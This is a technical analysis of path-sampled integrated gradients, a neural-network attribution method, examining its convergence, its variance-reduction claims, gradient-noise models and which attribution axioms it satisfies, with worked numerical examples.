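| Ten baselines, exact path integrals | 10 × K | ±0.09 | ±0.12 |
| One path point per baseline | 10 | ±0.17 | ±0.19 |
| Positions with density 2α | 10 | ±0.14 | ±0.13 |
| Uniform random positions | 10 | ±0.27 | ±0.14 |
| One random position in each tenth of the line | 10 | ±0.04 | ±0.03 |
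| Right-endpoint sum | 10 | +0.158 | +0.0028 |
| Right-endpoint sum, last term halved | 10 | +0.008 | −0.0005 |
| Midpoint sum | 10 | −0.004 | +0.0003 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 10 | 0 | −0.0001 |

On the sigmoid, the right-endpoint sum is about fifty times as accurate as uniform random positions, so its squared error is about 2,500 times smaller. This agrees with the published result. On x₁²x₂, the right-endpoint sum does slightly worse than drawing positions with density 2α. Its error is 1.5/m + 0.75/m², compared with 0.433/√m for the random draws, and it becomes the smaller of the two only at 13 steps. The sum's error shrinks faster as m grows, but its larger constant outweighs this when m is small.

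Drawing one position at random within each tenth of the line keeps the sum correct on average, as independent draws do, but prevents the positions from bunching together. For smooth functions, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/m^1.5.

With only five gradients, even Gauss–Legendre has a larger error on the sigmoid (0.017) than the right-endpoint sum (0.0036). Five positions are too few for a polynomial to fit the narrow peak, so Gauss–Legendre is more accurate only when there are more of them.

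PS-IG is no faster to compute than IG. Kamalov and colleagues say that their sum takes the same amount of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues already used the right-endpoint sum, with weight 1, in 2017, and its leading error is [h(1) − h(0)]/(2m). *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026), a paper on a method that combines IG with Shapley values, gives the same 1/m rate for ordinary IG. The reduction in error from order 1/√m to 1/m matters to someone who would otherwise have sampled baselines at random.

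### How smooth the model has to be

Kamalov and colleagues state the 1/m rate for "continuously differentiable functions". If this refers to the model, the condition is too weak. It guarantees only that the gradients are continuous, and a continuous gradient can oscillate so finely that the error shrinks more slowly than 1/m. The rate does hold if the weighted gradient has finite total variation V, which is the sum of the sizes of all its rises and falls along the line. The error of the right-endpoint sum is then at most V/m.

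The faster rules need more. Fanale assumes a model that is three times continuously differentiable to obtain an error of 1/k² for k path steps. For Gauss–Legendre, *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) gives a bound in which the 2m-th derivative of the integrand appears. On the interval from 0 to 1 the bound is

(m!)⁴ / [(2m + 1)((2m)!)³] × the largest 2m-th derivative

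With five positions, the fraction is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, but the tenth derivative of the sigmoid's weighted gradient exceeds 4 × 10¹², so the error bound is at least 1.7 for an attribution sum of 0.493. The actual error is far smaller than the bound, but the example shows how quickly a steep function can eliminate the rule's advantage.

In a ReLU network, the gradients are piecewise constant along the line, with jumps between the pieces. The right-endpoint sum keeps its 1/m rate as long as the total size of the jumps is finite, and the other rules generally fall back to that rate. For example, take the saturating model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), explained at x = 3 from baseline 0. Its gradient drops from 1 to 0 a third of the way along the line, and the exact PS-IG attribution is 1/6, or 0.167. The midpoint sum is off by −0.032 with 10 steps, +0.017 with 20, −0.008 with 40 and +0.004 with 80, so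 each doubling roughly halves the error instead of quartering it. With ten steps, the right-endpoint sum happens to be the most accurate of the three rules, with an error of 0.013 compared with 0.017 for Gauss–Legendre.

The Gauss–Legendre bound can be applied to a smooth function that closely approximates the network. *Resolvent-Type Data-Driven Learning of Generators for Unknown Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (2024) takes this approach for a function that need not be smooth. For a ReLU network, however, the bound grows as the approximation improves, because a closer approximation bends more sharply at each kink and so has larger high derivatives.

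A program can also avoid numerical error altogether by finding the kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that divides a line into the stretches on which a piecewise-linear network is linear. One gradient per stretch then gives exact IG. The method also works for uniform PS-IG, where a stretch from position a to position b contributes its gradient times (b² − a²)/2 times the displacement. In the model above, the single sloping stretch contributes 1 × (1/9)/2 × 3 = 1/6.

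The amount of computation depends on the number of stretches. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* gives a figure of about 14,000 gradients per image for large models, and notes that ExactLine cannot handle attention layers or some kinds of normalization. The 1/m rate is also less reassuring with so many stretches. A program that takes fifty steps across thousands of jumps samples only a small share of the gradients, so the error may shrink more like that of a random sample until the steps are short enough to follow the jumps.

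### Baselines drawn from data

Expected gradients (EG) has no comparable shortcut, because each baseline from the dataset has its own line to the input. In the two-feature example, the lines from (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the input (1, 1) meet only at the input. A gradient on one line doesn't determine the gradients on the others, and no function of a single path position can replace the average over baselines. A program can still space its steps evenly along each line, but it must choose how many lines to cover.

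Splitting the variance shows how to choose. Let V_between be the variance of exact IG from one baseline to another, and V_along the average variance that comes from evaluating a path at one random point instead of integrating over it. With B baselines and K random points on each path, the variance of the estimate is

V_between/B + V_along/(B × K)

If the program computes N = B × K gradients in total, the second term is V_along/N however it divides them between baselines and points per path. Only the first term depends on the division, and it is smallest when every gradient has its own baseline. Sampling more points on the same path reduces the error in that path's estimate, but not the error from differences between baselines.

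The formula applies to PS-IG too, where it can be checked on x₁²x₂. There V_between is 0.080 and V_along is 0.214. With a budget of 50 gradients, the typical errors are:

| Baselines | Points per path | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.291 |

The conclusion changes if obtaining baselines also takes time, for instance because the program reads them from a disk. If a new baseline takes as long to obtain as c gradients take to compute, the variance for a fixed total time is smallest when K = √(c × V_along/V_between), rounded to a whole number of at least one. With the figures above and c = 10, K is about five points per path.

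Erion and colleagues reduced the number of samples further, to one per training example, when they trained networks with a penalty on their attributions. One such penalty discourages large differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. Using IG for the penalty would have required hundreds of additional gradients per training step. A single sample was enough because the errors average out over the many steps of training. Over a full pass through the data, every training example also serves as a baseline. To avoid loading more data, they shifted the current batch by one place, so that each example became the baseline for another.

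Single draws are acceptable during training because nobody looks at the individual attributions. Erion and colleagues averaged 100 draws to display the attributions of a trained model. In the running example, one draw of this kind has a typical error of 0.54 on a value of 0.75. Averaging over training steps is imperfect when the penalty is not linear. The average of a squared noisy attribution is the square of the true attribution plus the variance of the noise, so a squared penalty would also discourage attributions that vary between baselines. This differs from the penalty as written, though the difference may be harmless or even welcome.

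Michiels and colleagues found an exception to the rule of one point per baseline. Their causal method divides each feature's movement along the line into a part that its causes explain and a remainder. The remainder may not change at a constant rate, so their method, unlike IG, EG and PS-IG, has to estimate its rate of change from the difference between neighbouring path positions. This estimate is poor when the positions are far apart. For the same number of gradients, their version with many baselines and few steps recovered causal effects less well than the version with one baseline and many steps.

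### Steps and positions in trained networks

The toy functions converge within a few dozen steps, but trained networks often need many more. Comparing against exact values, Sotoudeh found that the earlier rules of thumb gave relative errors of 25–45%, far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues reported. Part of the difference may arise because Sundararajan and colleagues checked the sum of the attributions, where errors in individual features can cancel.

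*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports tests on language models with nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. The sums for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models changed little beyond 500 steps. The sums for a Qwen model varied more, and the experiments used 1,000 steps for it.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* measured the gap between the sum of the IG attributions and the change in output for an image classifier, InceptionV3, on about 40,000 ImageNet images. Its method, RiemannOpt, uses 200 images to estimate how fast the gradients change at each position, then places the steps more densely where the gradients change fastest. The table gives the gap relative to the change in output.

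| Steps | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| Chosen by RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

With even spacing, the first doubling of the number of steps divides the gap by 1.9, slightly less than the factor of 2 expected from the 1/m rate, and the next two divide it by 2.3 and 2.5. But the gap starts so high that it is still slightly above 5% at 128 steps. Choosing the positions helps considerably at 16 steps but hardly at all at 128. *Integrated Decision Gradients* likewise reports that adaptive steps have only a minor effect on ordinary IG but clearly benefit its own method.

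How quickly the PS-IG sum converges depends on how fast the weighted gradient changes along the path. Under uniform sampling, that rate is h + αh′, where h′ is the slope of h. InceptionV3's gradients change fastest around α = 0.1, where the weight reduces the contribution of h′ to about a tenth. This steep part of the path makes IG hard to compute but matters much less for PS-IG, so the PS-IG sum may need fewer steps on such a network, though nobody has published that measurement.

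Choosing the sample positions for a right- or left-endpoint sum reduces the error by a constant factor but does not change how quickly it shrinks as m grows. For x₁²x₂, the best spacing has density 2α and lowers the leading error from 1.5/m to 1.125/m. Switching to midpoints reduces the error far more for a smooth function and requires no preparation.

### Checking a computation without knowing the answer

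For a trained network, there is usually no exact value to compare the estimates with, so users of IG check completeness. If the attributions do not add up to F(x) − F(x′), they increase the number of steps. This check does not work for PS-IG, because its attributions are not supposed to add up to that total. For x₁²x₂, the gap would still be 0.25 after a million steps.

Kamalov and colleagues supply the right target for the sum of the PS-IG attributions, which is F(x) minus the average output at the sampled baselines. The check can reuse the outputs that the program obtains when it computes the gradients, but their average is itself an estimate with an error. With the ten right endpoints, the average is 0.3025 instead of 0.25, so the target becomes 0.6975. The attributions sum to 0.9075, which makes the gap 0.21, although the true error is 0.158. Averaging the output over many more positions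 gives a better target and requires only forward passes. With a thousand midpoints, the gap agrees with the true error to three decimals.

A large gap is a reliable warning, whether the cause is too few steps or a wrong weight, but a small gap does not prove that individual attributions are accurate. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* points out that positive and negative errors cancel in the sum, so the gap is only a lower bound on the total error. The function x₁³ − x₂³ is an extreme case. Its output is zero everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the exact PS-IG attributions are 0.75 and −0.75. The right-endpoint sum with ten steps gives 0.9075 and −0.9075. Both are 21% too large in magnitude, but they still add up to zero, the correct total. The check can therefore fail where users need it most, because IG is also said to pick up noise on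 plateaus where large gradients cancel.

Comparing two step counts feature by feature avoids this. With right endpoints, the comparison needs no extra gradient evaluations, because every second position in a ten-step sum belongs to the five-step sum. Five steps give x₁ an attribution of 1.08 and ten give 0.9075. Doubling the steps roughly halves an error proportional to 1/m, so the difference of 0.17 is close to the remaining error of 0.158. Subtracting the difference from the ten-step value gives 0.735, which is about ten times closer to the exact value of 0.75. With random draws, the error for each feature can be estimated by dividing the standard deviation of its individual results by √m.

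## Does sampling baselines along the path reduce variance?

Kamalov and colleagues claim that uniform PS-IG cuts the variance of an attribution to one third of IG's. This is correct for the kind of noise they assume. But PS-IG also shrinks the attributions, by half if the gradient is constant. Relative to the squared attribution, the variance is then a third higher than IG's. PS-IG does have an advantage if the noise is concentrated near the baseline or the gradient grows towards the input.

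### What varies?

Three quantities are easily confused. The first is the error from random draws, which shrinks as a program computes more gradients. An evenly spaced sum does not have this error.

Another source of variance is the spread between baselines, which depends on how the model behaves along the line. For x₁²x₂ with uniformly distributed baselines, x₁'s attribution has a variance of 0.036 across baselines. PS-IG averages over this spread.

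The theorem concerns gradient-noise variance, which is the variance of the attribution when the gradients are treated as random. A trained network always returns the same gradients for the same input, so this randomness needs some interpretation. It could come from retraining the network from another random start, or from shifting the input slightly. Kamalov and colleagues describe low variance as robustness to the model's "local volatility", which fits shifting the input better.

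### Where the one third comes from

Kamalov and colleagues write the gradient of feature i at path position α as

hᵢ(α) = μᵢ(α) + ξᵢ(α)

where μᵢ is a fixed signal and ξᵢ is random noise that averages to zero. The noise is equally strong everywhere on the line, and its values at any two positions are uncorrelated, however close the positions are. Noise of this kind is called white noise.

The effect of a weight is easiest to see with m evenly spaced gradients, each carrying independent noise of variance v. Multiplying a gradient by w(α) multiplies its noise variance by w(α)². The variances of independent terms add up, and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m². The attribution therefore has variance

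dᵢ² × (v/m) × (average of w² over the positions)

With many steps, the average approaches ∫₀¹ w(α)² dα. This integral is 1 for IG, so the variance of PS-IG is ∫₀¹ G(α)² dα times the variance of IG. For uniform sampling, G(α) = α, so PS-IG has one third of the variance of IG. Kamalov and colleagues reach the same formula for continuous noise, with a constant σ² in place of v/m.

They conclude that PS-IG has a lower variance than IG for every continuous sampling density, because a cumulative probability never exceeds 1 and its square integrates to less than 1. But any weight between 0 and 1 that is not 1 almost everywhere also lowers the variance. For example, sampling the far end of the path gives the weight 1 − α, which also reduces the variance to one third, although it favours early gradients over late ones.

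The theorem therefore doesn't support Kamalov and colleagues' explanation of it, that PS-IG filters out noise from early in the path. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, suppressing the late gradients works just as well.

### The simulation

Kamalov and colleagues checked the formula on three functions of three variables. They added normally distributed noise with variance 1 to the gradients along the line, computed both attributions, and repeated this 1,000 times.

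| Function | Variance of IG | Variance of PS-IG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 0.00992 | 0.00333 | 0.3356 |
| Quadratic, x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₃² | 0.01003 | 0.00335 | 0.3337 |
| Sigmoid, σ(10(x̄ − 0.5)) | 0.00982 | 0.00333 | 0.3394 |

The ratios agree with the theory. With 1,000 trials, such a ratio typically differs from its true value by about 0.01 if both methods receive the same noise, and by about 0.02 if each receives separate noise.

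Kamalov and colleagues do not give the number of steps. If the displacement is 1 and each score belongs to a single feature, the IG variance is 1/m for m steps, so a value near 0.01 implies about 100.

They conclude from the results that PS-IG filters noise "regardless of the underlying model architecture". However, they used no neural network, and the choice of function could not have affected the outcome, because the signal is the same in every trial and adds nothing to the variance. The three rows are in effect the same experiment run three times, and they confirm the formula for noise that satisfies its assumptions by construction.

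### The signal shrinks too

Suppose a feature has a constant gradient of 2 and a displacement of 1, and that white noise gives its IG attribution a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares PS-IG with IG multiplied by a constant. The calculations from here on were done by hand and do not come from Kamalov and colleagues.

| Method | Average attribution | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the average |
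|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 2 | 0.1 | 5% |
| IG times 1/√3 | 1.155 | 0.058 | 5% |
| IG times 1/2 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Uniform PS-IG | 1 | 0.058 | 5.8% |

Multiplying IG by 1/√3 (about 0.58) reduces the variance exactly as much as PS-IG does, without improving the explanation. PS-IG halves the signal but divides the noise only by √3, so its variance relative to the squared signal is (1/3)/(1/4) = 4/3 of IG's. Halving IG gives the same average as PS-IG with less noise.

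This matters even to a user who only wants to rank the features. If a second feature has a gradient of 1.8 and independent noise of the same strength, IG ranks the two features in the wrong order 7.9% of the time, and PS-IG does so 11.0% of the time.

No other weight does better than IG in this setting. For a constant gradient, the variance relative to the squared signal is proportional to ∫w²/(∫w)². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the squared integral of a product is at most the product of the integrals of the squares. Applied to w and the constant function 1, it gives

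(∫₀¹ w(α) dα)² ≤ ∫₀¹ 1² dα × ∫₀¹ w(α)² dα = ∫₀¹ w(α)² dα

so the ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the weight is constant. Averaging reduces noise best when all the gradients count equally. With 100 gradients, uniform PS-IG is as noisy as an equal average of 75.

| Method | Variance compared with IG, ∫w² | Weight mass, ∫w | Relative variance, ∫w²/(∫w)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 | 1 | 1 |
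| PS-IG, density 2(1 − s) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| PS-IG, uniform | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| PS-IG, density 2s | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| PS-IG, all baselines at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| PS-IG, uniform over the last tenth | 0.033 | 0.05 | 13.3 |
| PWIG, weight exp(α) | 3.19 | 1.72 | 1.08 |

Sampling only from the last tenth of the line reduces the raw variance to one thirtieth, the largest reduction in the table, but has by far the worst relative variance. The weight exp(α), from Kamalov and colleagues' 2025 dementia paper, more than triples the raw variance. Dividing this weight by e lowers the variance to 0.43 of IG's without changing the normalised brain maps. Only the last column stays the same when the weight is rescaled. The exponential weight's value in that column, 1.08, means that it makes the maps slightly noisier than IG's for white noise and a constant gradient.

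Published comparisons on trained networks can have the same problem. Myana and colleagues slightly perturbed each of 100 ImageNet images in 50 random ways and measured how much the attribution maps changed. One of their measures is the largest change in the map, and another is the change divided by the size of the map.

Myana and colleagues included SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad was 5 to 17 times more stable than IG on all six networks by the first measure. By the second, it was less than a third as stable as IG on ResNet101, about as stable on three networks and clearly more stable on only two. Their own method was about 8,000 times more stable than IG on ResNet101 by the first measure and 28 times more stable by the second.

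They also propose a noise score equal to −log₁₀ of the estimated noise variance in a map. Halving every attribution raises this score by 0.6, so scores are comparable only between maps on the same scale. Without rescaling, PS-IG would score well simply because its attributions are smaller.

### When a rising weight helps

The comparison changes if the gradient is not constant. Let c be a feature's PS-IG attribution divided by its IG attribution, both without noise. Under uniform sampling, if the gradient is never negative, c is the signal's average position along the path. If the noise is white, PS-IG's variance divided by its squared attribution is 1/(3c²) times the same ratio for IG. PS-IG is therefore less noisy relative to its size when c exceeds 1/√3, or about 0.58.

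| Function and line | c | Relative variance compared with IG |
|---|---|---|
| x₁²x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Quadratic function above, from all zeros to all ones | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Linear function | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Sigmoid above, from all zeros to all ones | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 2 | 0.25 | 5.33 |

If the published simulation used these lines, PS-IG lowered the relative variance for the quadratic function and raised it for the other two.

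By the same inequality, the best weight for white noise is proportional to the signal. The weight α is therefore ideal for the quadratic function, whose gradients grow in proportion to α. It works badly on a saturating function, where it suppresses the early gradients that carry the signal and retains noise from the plateau. A single weight cannot be ideal for every feature unless all the features' gradients follow the same curve.

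The noise may also vary in strength along the line. For a constant gradient and uncorrelated noise, the relative variance of uniform PS-IG is IG's multiplied by four times the average of α², weighted by the noise variance at each position. If all the noise is in the first tenth of the line, the relative variance is only 0.013 times IG's, because PS-IG gives almost no weight to that stretch. If all the noise is in the last tenth, it is 3.6 times IG's.

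PS-IG still has a small advantage if the noise is spread evenly over the first 85% of the line and absent from the rest. But it is at a disadvantage whenever the noise is symmetric about the midpoint, unless all of the noise is exactly at the midpoint. For example, noise confined to the first and last thirds gives a relative variance of 1.48.

The available evidence from trained networks does not suggest that the noise is mainly near the baseline. Myana and colleagues measured an image classifier's output along the line for 100 ImageNet images, using 200 steps for each. On average, the output was flat at first, then changed rapidly and finally levelled off. They say gradient spikes are noisier on both flat stretches, but they plot the output and how each method concentrates its weights on particular pixels, not the noise itself.

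If the gradients are noisy near both ends of the path, the weight should be low at both ends. Sampling both the baseline and the explained point along the path gives such a weight, 2α(1 − α). With white noise in the outer thirds of the path and a constant signal in the middle third, this weight reduces the relative variance to 0.36 times that of IG, while uniform PS-IG increases it to 1.48 times.

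Kapishnikov and colleagues plotted the gradients for one image and found that they remained large all the way to the input, even though the model's output hardly changed after position 0.3. In a simplified version of this case, the signal is spread evenly over the first 30% of the line and white noise over the remaining 70%. PS-IG then cuts the raw variance by more than half but makes the relative variance about 21 times as large.

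### Is gradient noise white?

Kamalov and colleagues base their noise model on *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017), which studied untrained networks with random weights. The simplest networks in that paper take a single number as input and have 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. Balduzzi and colleagues plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are close together, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise.

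Balduzzi and colleagues also derived how the correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends on L, the number of layers between a neuron and the output:

| Network | Correlation | With 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ | 0.001 |
| Residual, without batch normalization | (3/4)ᴸ | 0.056 |

A residual network has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network. With both, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Scaling down each layer's contribution by a factor β slows the fall further. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is practically zero.

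They found the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In plain networks, the similarities between the gradients of different images quickly disappeared as depth increased, while in residual networks they were still visible at 50 layers.

These results concern pairs of inputs that share only half of their active neurons in each layer, but neighbouring points on an IG path usually share far more. The derivation counts the routes through the network on which every neuron is active for both inputs, so the correlation in a plain network is roughly the shared fraction raised to the power L, the number of layers. If two points share 98% of their active neurons, the correlation is still about 0.62 after 24 layers. Gradients can therefore be similar at nearby points even if they look independent at widely spaced ones.

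Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect and left open what role it plays during training. Later work nevertheless used it to explain noisy attribution maps. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that the scattered pixels in IG maps reflect gradients that fluctuate like white noise. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) adds that the number of jumps in a ReLU network's gradient can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case.

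Kapishnikov and colleagues made a more direct measurement on a trained network. For a photograph of a house finch, they compared the gradients at positions 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with those at every other step, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They report that gradients along the line tend to be correlated, so their unwanted parts do not cancel when summed. This is evidence against independent noise, but it comes from one image, and any signal the gradients share would also raise the similarity.

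Correlation between the noise at different positions reduces PS-IG's disadvantage but does not turn it into an advantage. In the extreme case, the noise has the same random value z at every position. If the gradient is also constant, the weight multiplies both the signal and the noise by ∫w, so the variance falls to 1/4 of IG's but the relative variance equals IG's. The next table assumes a constant gradient and equally strong noise everywhere, with a correlation of exp(−|α − β|/ℓ) between the noise at positions α and β. A larger ℓ means that the noise changes more slowly along the line.

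| Correlation of the noise | Variance compared with IG | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 1.33 |
| ℓ = 0.1 | 0.316 | 1.26 |
| ℓ = 1 | 0.265 | 1.06 |
| Complete | 0.25 | 1 |

The raw reduction is therefore largest when the weighting does nothing useful at all.

Some researchers doubt that the unwanted part of the gradient is random. *IDGI* (2023) defines noise as the part of each step that leaves the output unchanged. Suppose both features have a displacement of 1 and the gradient is a constant (3, −1), so the output rises by 2. IG assigns the features 3 and −1. *IDGI* keeps only movement in the direction of the gradient, which gives 1.8 and 0.2. The differences, 1.2 and −1.2, sum to zero and count as noise.

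PS-IG assigns 1.5 and −0.5, so it halves this noise and everything else. A path weight multiplies every feature's gradient at a given position by the same number, so it cannot separate this noise from the rest there. For the same reason, it cannot smooth out differences between neighbouring pixels unless those differences arise mostly where the weight is small.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) goes further and treats a noisy-looking gradient as a sign that the network relies on fine detail in the image. If so, the speckle belongs in the map. The paper links the amount of fine detail in the gradient to the amount in the function the network computes, assuming that nearby pixels are strongly correlated.

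### White noise slows convergence

The variance claim also conflicts with the convergence claim. Kamalov and colleagues derive the 1/m rate for smooth functions, whose gradients change little from one step to the next, but white noise has unrelated values at neighbouring positions. If each gradient has independent noise of variance v, the evenly spaced PS-IG sum for a feature with displacement 1 has a typical noise error of about √(v/(3m)), which shrinks only as 1/√m, the same rate as for random draws.

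In the linear function from the simulation, each feature has a gradient of 1. With 100 right-endpoint steps and no noise, the PS-IG sum is off by 0.005. The noise that Kamalov and colleagues added produces a typical error of 0.058, more than ten times as large. Reducing the noise error to 0.005 would take about 13,000 gradients. Their convergence test used the sigmoid without noise, so this error did not appear in it.

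Real gradients may lie between these extremes. Four of the six networks that Myana and colleagues tested use smooth alternatives to ReLU, so their gradients have no jumps, though they can still change quickly. Suppose the noise in a network's gradients varies smoothly and stays roughly constant over distances of about 0.001 on the line. If the steps are much longer than that, the noise is practically independent from one step to the next, and the error shrinks as 1/√m. Much shorter steps capture the noise's smooth variation and restore the 1/m rate, but the result then converges to an integral that still contains the noise, so computing more gradients no longer removes it.

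At that point, the one-third formula and the faster rate can both hold. But getting there would take several thousand steps, far more than is usual for IG.

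## Which axioms still hold?

PS-IG attributions generally do not add up to the change in output, so completeness fails. Kamalov and colleagues acknowledge this and replace completeness with a modified sum rule. They state that implementation invariance, linearity, symmetry and zero attribution for an unused feature still hold, which is correct if the sampling density does not depend on the model. Without completeness, a feature can also get an attribution of zero even when it is the only one that differs between baseline and input and it changes the output. They do not mention this problem. The counterexamples and numerical values below are hand calculations, not results from their paper.

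### Four axioms that survive

The proofs start from the weighted form of PS-IG,

PS-IGᵢ = dᵢ × ∫₀¹ G(α) hᵢ(α) dα

where dᵢ is feature i's displacement and hᵢ(α) is its derivative at path position α. Kamalov and colleagues proved the four axioms for any fixed weight in the appendix of their 2025 dementia paper. A density chosen in advance fixes the weight G, so the same short arguments apply to PS-IG.

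Implementation invariance holds because networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives, and nothing else in the formula depends on the network.

Linearity still holds. For a model aF₁ + bF₂, the derivative with respect to feature i is a times the derivative of F₁ plus b times that of F₂. Multiplying by G and integrating preserves this weighted sum, so the model's attribution for feature i is a times that of F₁ plus b times that of F₂.

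If the model ignores feature i, then hᵢ is zero everywhere, so feature i's attribution is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this requirement sensitivity(b), and others call it the dummy axiom.

The symmetry axiom applies when swapping features i and j never changes the output and the two features have equal values in the baseline and in the input. The features are then equal at every point on the line from baseline to input, so the model's symmetry makes their derivatives equal there. Their displacements from the baseline are also equal, so they receive the same attribution.

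These proofs assume that the derivatives exist everywhere on the line except at isolated points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that this assumption can fail. For max(x₁, x₂), the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the kink where x₁ = x₂, so IG is undefined.

Software returns attributions even where the gradient is undefined, but they can depend on how the network is written. One network might compute the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and another as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. If x₁ = x₂ along the whole path and ReLU is given slope 0 at 0, as is common, uniform PS-IG gives (0, 0.5) for one network and (0.5, 0) for the other. This violates both implementation invariance and symmetry. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation gives 0.25 to each feature. IG has the same problem. Such ties can occur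 when a network takes the maximum over neighbouring pixels in a uniformly coloured area.

### When the density depends on the model

The proof of linearity uses the same G for F₁, F₂ and their combination. This condition can fail if a program samples baselines with a density proportional to the size of the path derivative, because G then depends on the model. For example, the models x₁ and x₂² give different densities along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

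| Model | Density p(s) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂² | 2s | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁ + x₂² | (1 + 2s)/2 | 5/12 | 7/12 |

Linearity would require 1/2 and 1/2 in the last row. Adding x₂² to the model does not change how the output responds to x₁, but it moves the baselines closer to the input, so x₁'s attribution falls from 0.5 to about 0.42. If all three models used uniform sampling, the attributions in the last row would be 1/2 and 2/3, the same values the separate models would give.

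Implementation invariance still holds because networks that compute the same function have the same path derivative and therefore the same density. It could fail if the density depended on something inside the network, such as the activity of a particular layer.

Linearity matters most for explaining an ensemble, a model that averages the outputs of several others. One can get the ensemble's attributions by averaging its members' attributions if the density is fixed, but has to compute them separately if the density adapts to each model.

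### What the attributions add up to

IG is complete for every baseline, so the attributions from a baseline at position s add up to F(x) minus the output there. Averaging over s gives the rule that replaces completeness:

Σᵢ PS-IGᵢ = F(x) − E[F(x′ + s(x − x′))]

The attributions therefore explain the gap between the output at the input and the average output at the sampled baselines.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, formulate axioms for methods that average IG over any distribution of baselines. The rule is a special case of their completeness axiom, which has the same form but takes the average over that distribution.

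The gap can be very small. If a classifier's output climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 30% of the line and then stays at 1, the average output is 0.85, so the PS-IG attributions add up to only 0.15. Their sum can even be negative when the output rises from one end of the line to the other, if the output is higher at most of the sampled baselines than at the input.

Kamalov and colleagues call the average a "smoothed baseline" prediction and regard it as robust to local fluctuations at x′. The sum of the PS-IG attributions does have this robustness. If the output is 0.3 too high at the original baseline and this error fades evenly to zero over the first 1% of the line, the sum of the IG attributions changes by 0.3, but the PS-IG sum changes by only 0.0015. However, errors further along the line can affect the PS-IG sum without affecting the IG sum. If the output is 0.3 too high throughout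 the middle third, the PS-IG sum falls by 0.1 and the IG sum stays the same.

The part of the output change that PS-IG leaves out is the residual:

R = E[F(x′ + s(x − x′))] − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ (1 − G(α)) F′(α) dα

where F′ is the path derivative. Kamalov and colleagues conclude from the integral form that a weighted attribution is complete only if the weight is 1 everywhere, or at least wherever the output changes. This is sufficient but not necessary, because positive and negative parts of an integral can cancel.

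Suppose the output along the line is sin(2πα) and the sampling is uniform. The weight is below 1 everywhere except at the input, and the output changes almost everywhere. R is still 0, because the sine starts at 0 and its average over a full period is 0.

In that example the total change in output is also zero, but it need not be. If the output along the path is 3α² − 2α, it starts at 0, dips to −1/3 and ends at 1, with an average of 0. The PS-IG attributions then add up to 1, the full change. They add up to the full change exactly when the average output at the sampled baselines equals the output at the original baseline.

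Kamalov and colleagues' condition is correct for a model whose output never falls along the line, because the integrand of R is then never negative and its values cannot cancel. The condition is also essentially correct for completeness as an axiom, which must hold for every model. If a weight g differs from 1 at more than isolated positions, a model with path derivative 1 − g has residual ∫(1 − g)², which is positive.

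### A feature that changes the output can get zero

Sundararajan and colleagues' stronger axiom, sensitivity(a), requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution if the baseline and the input differ only in that feature and have different outputs. They rejected the plain gradient because it violates this axiom in the saturating model 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Uniform PS-IG violates it too. Let F(t) = 4t − 3t², with baseline 0 and input 1. The output goes from 0 to 1, but

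PS-IG = ∫₀¹ α(4 − 6α) dα = 2 − 2 = 0

The output rises from 0 to 4/3 at t = 2/3, then falls to 1. Its average over the line is also 1, so the attribution, which is the final output minus this average, is 0. For F(t) = 6t − 5t², the output also goes from 0 to 1, but its average is 4/3. The attribution is therefore −1/3, even though the feature raised the output.

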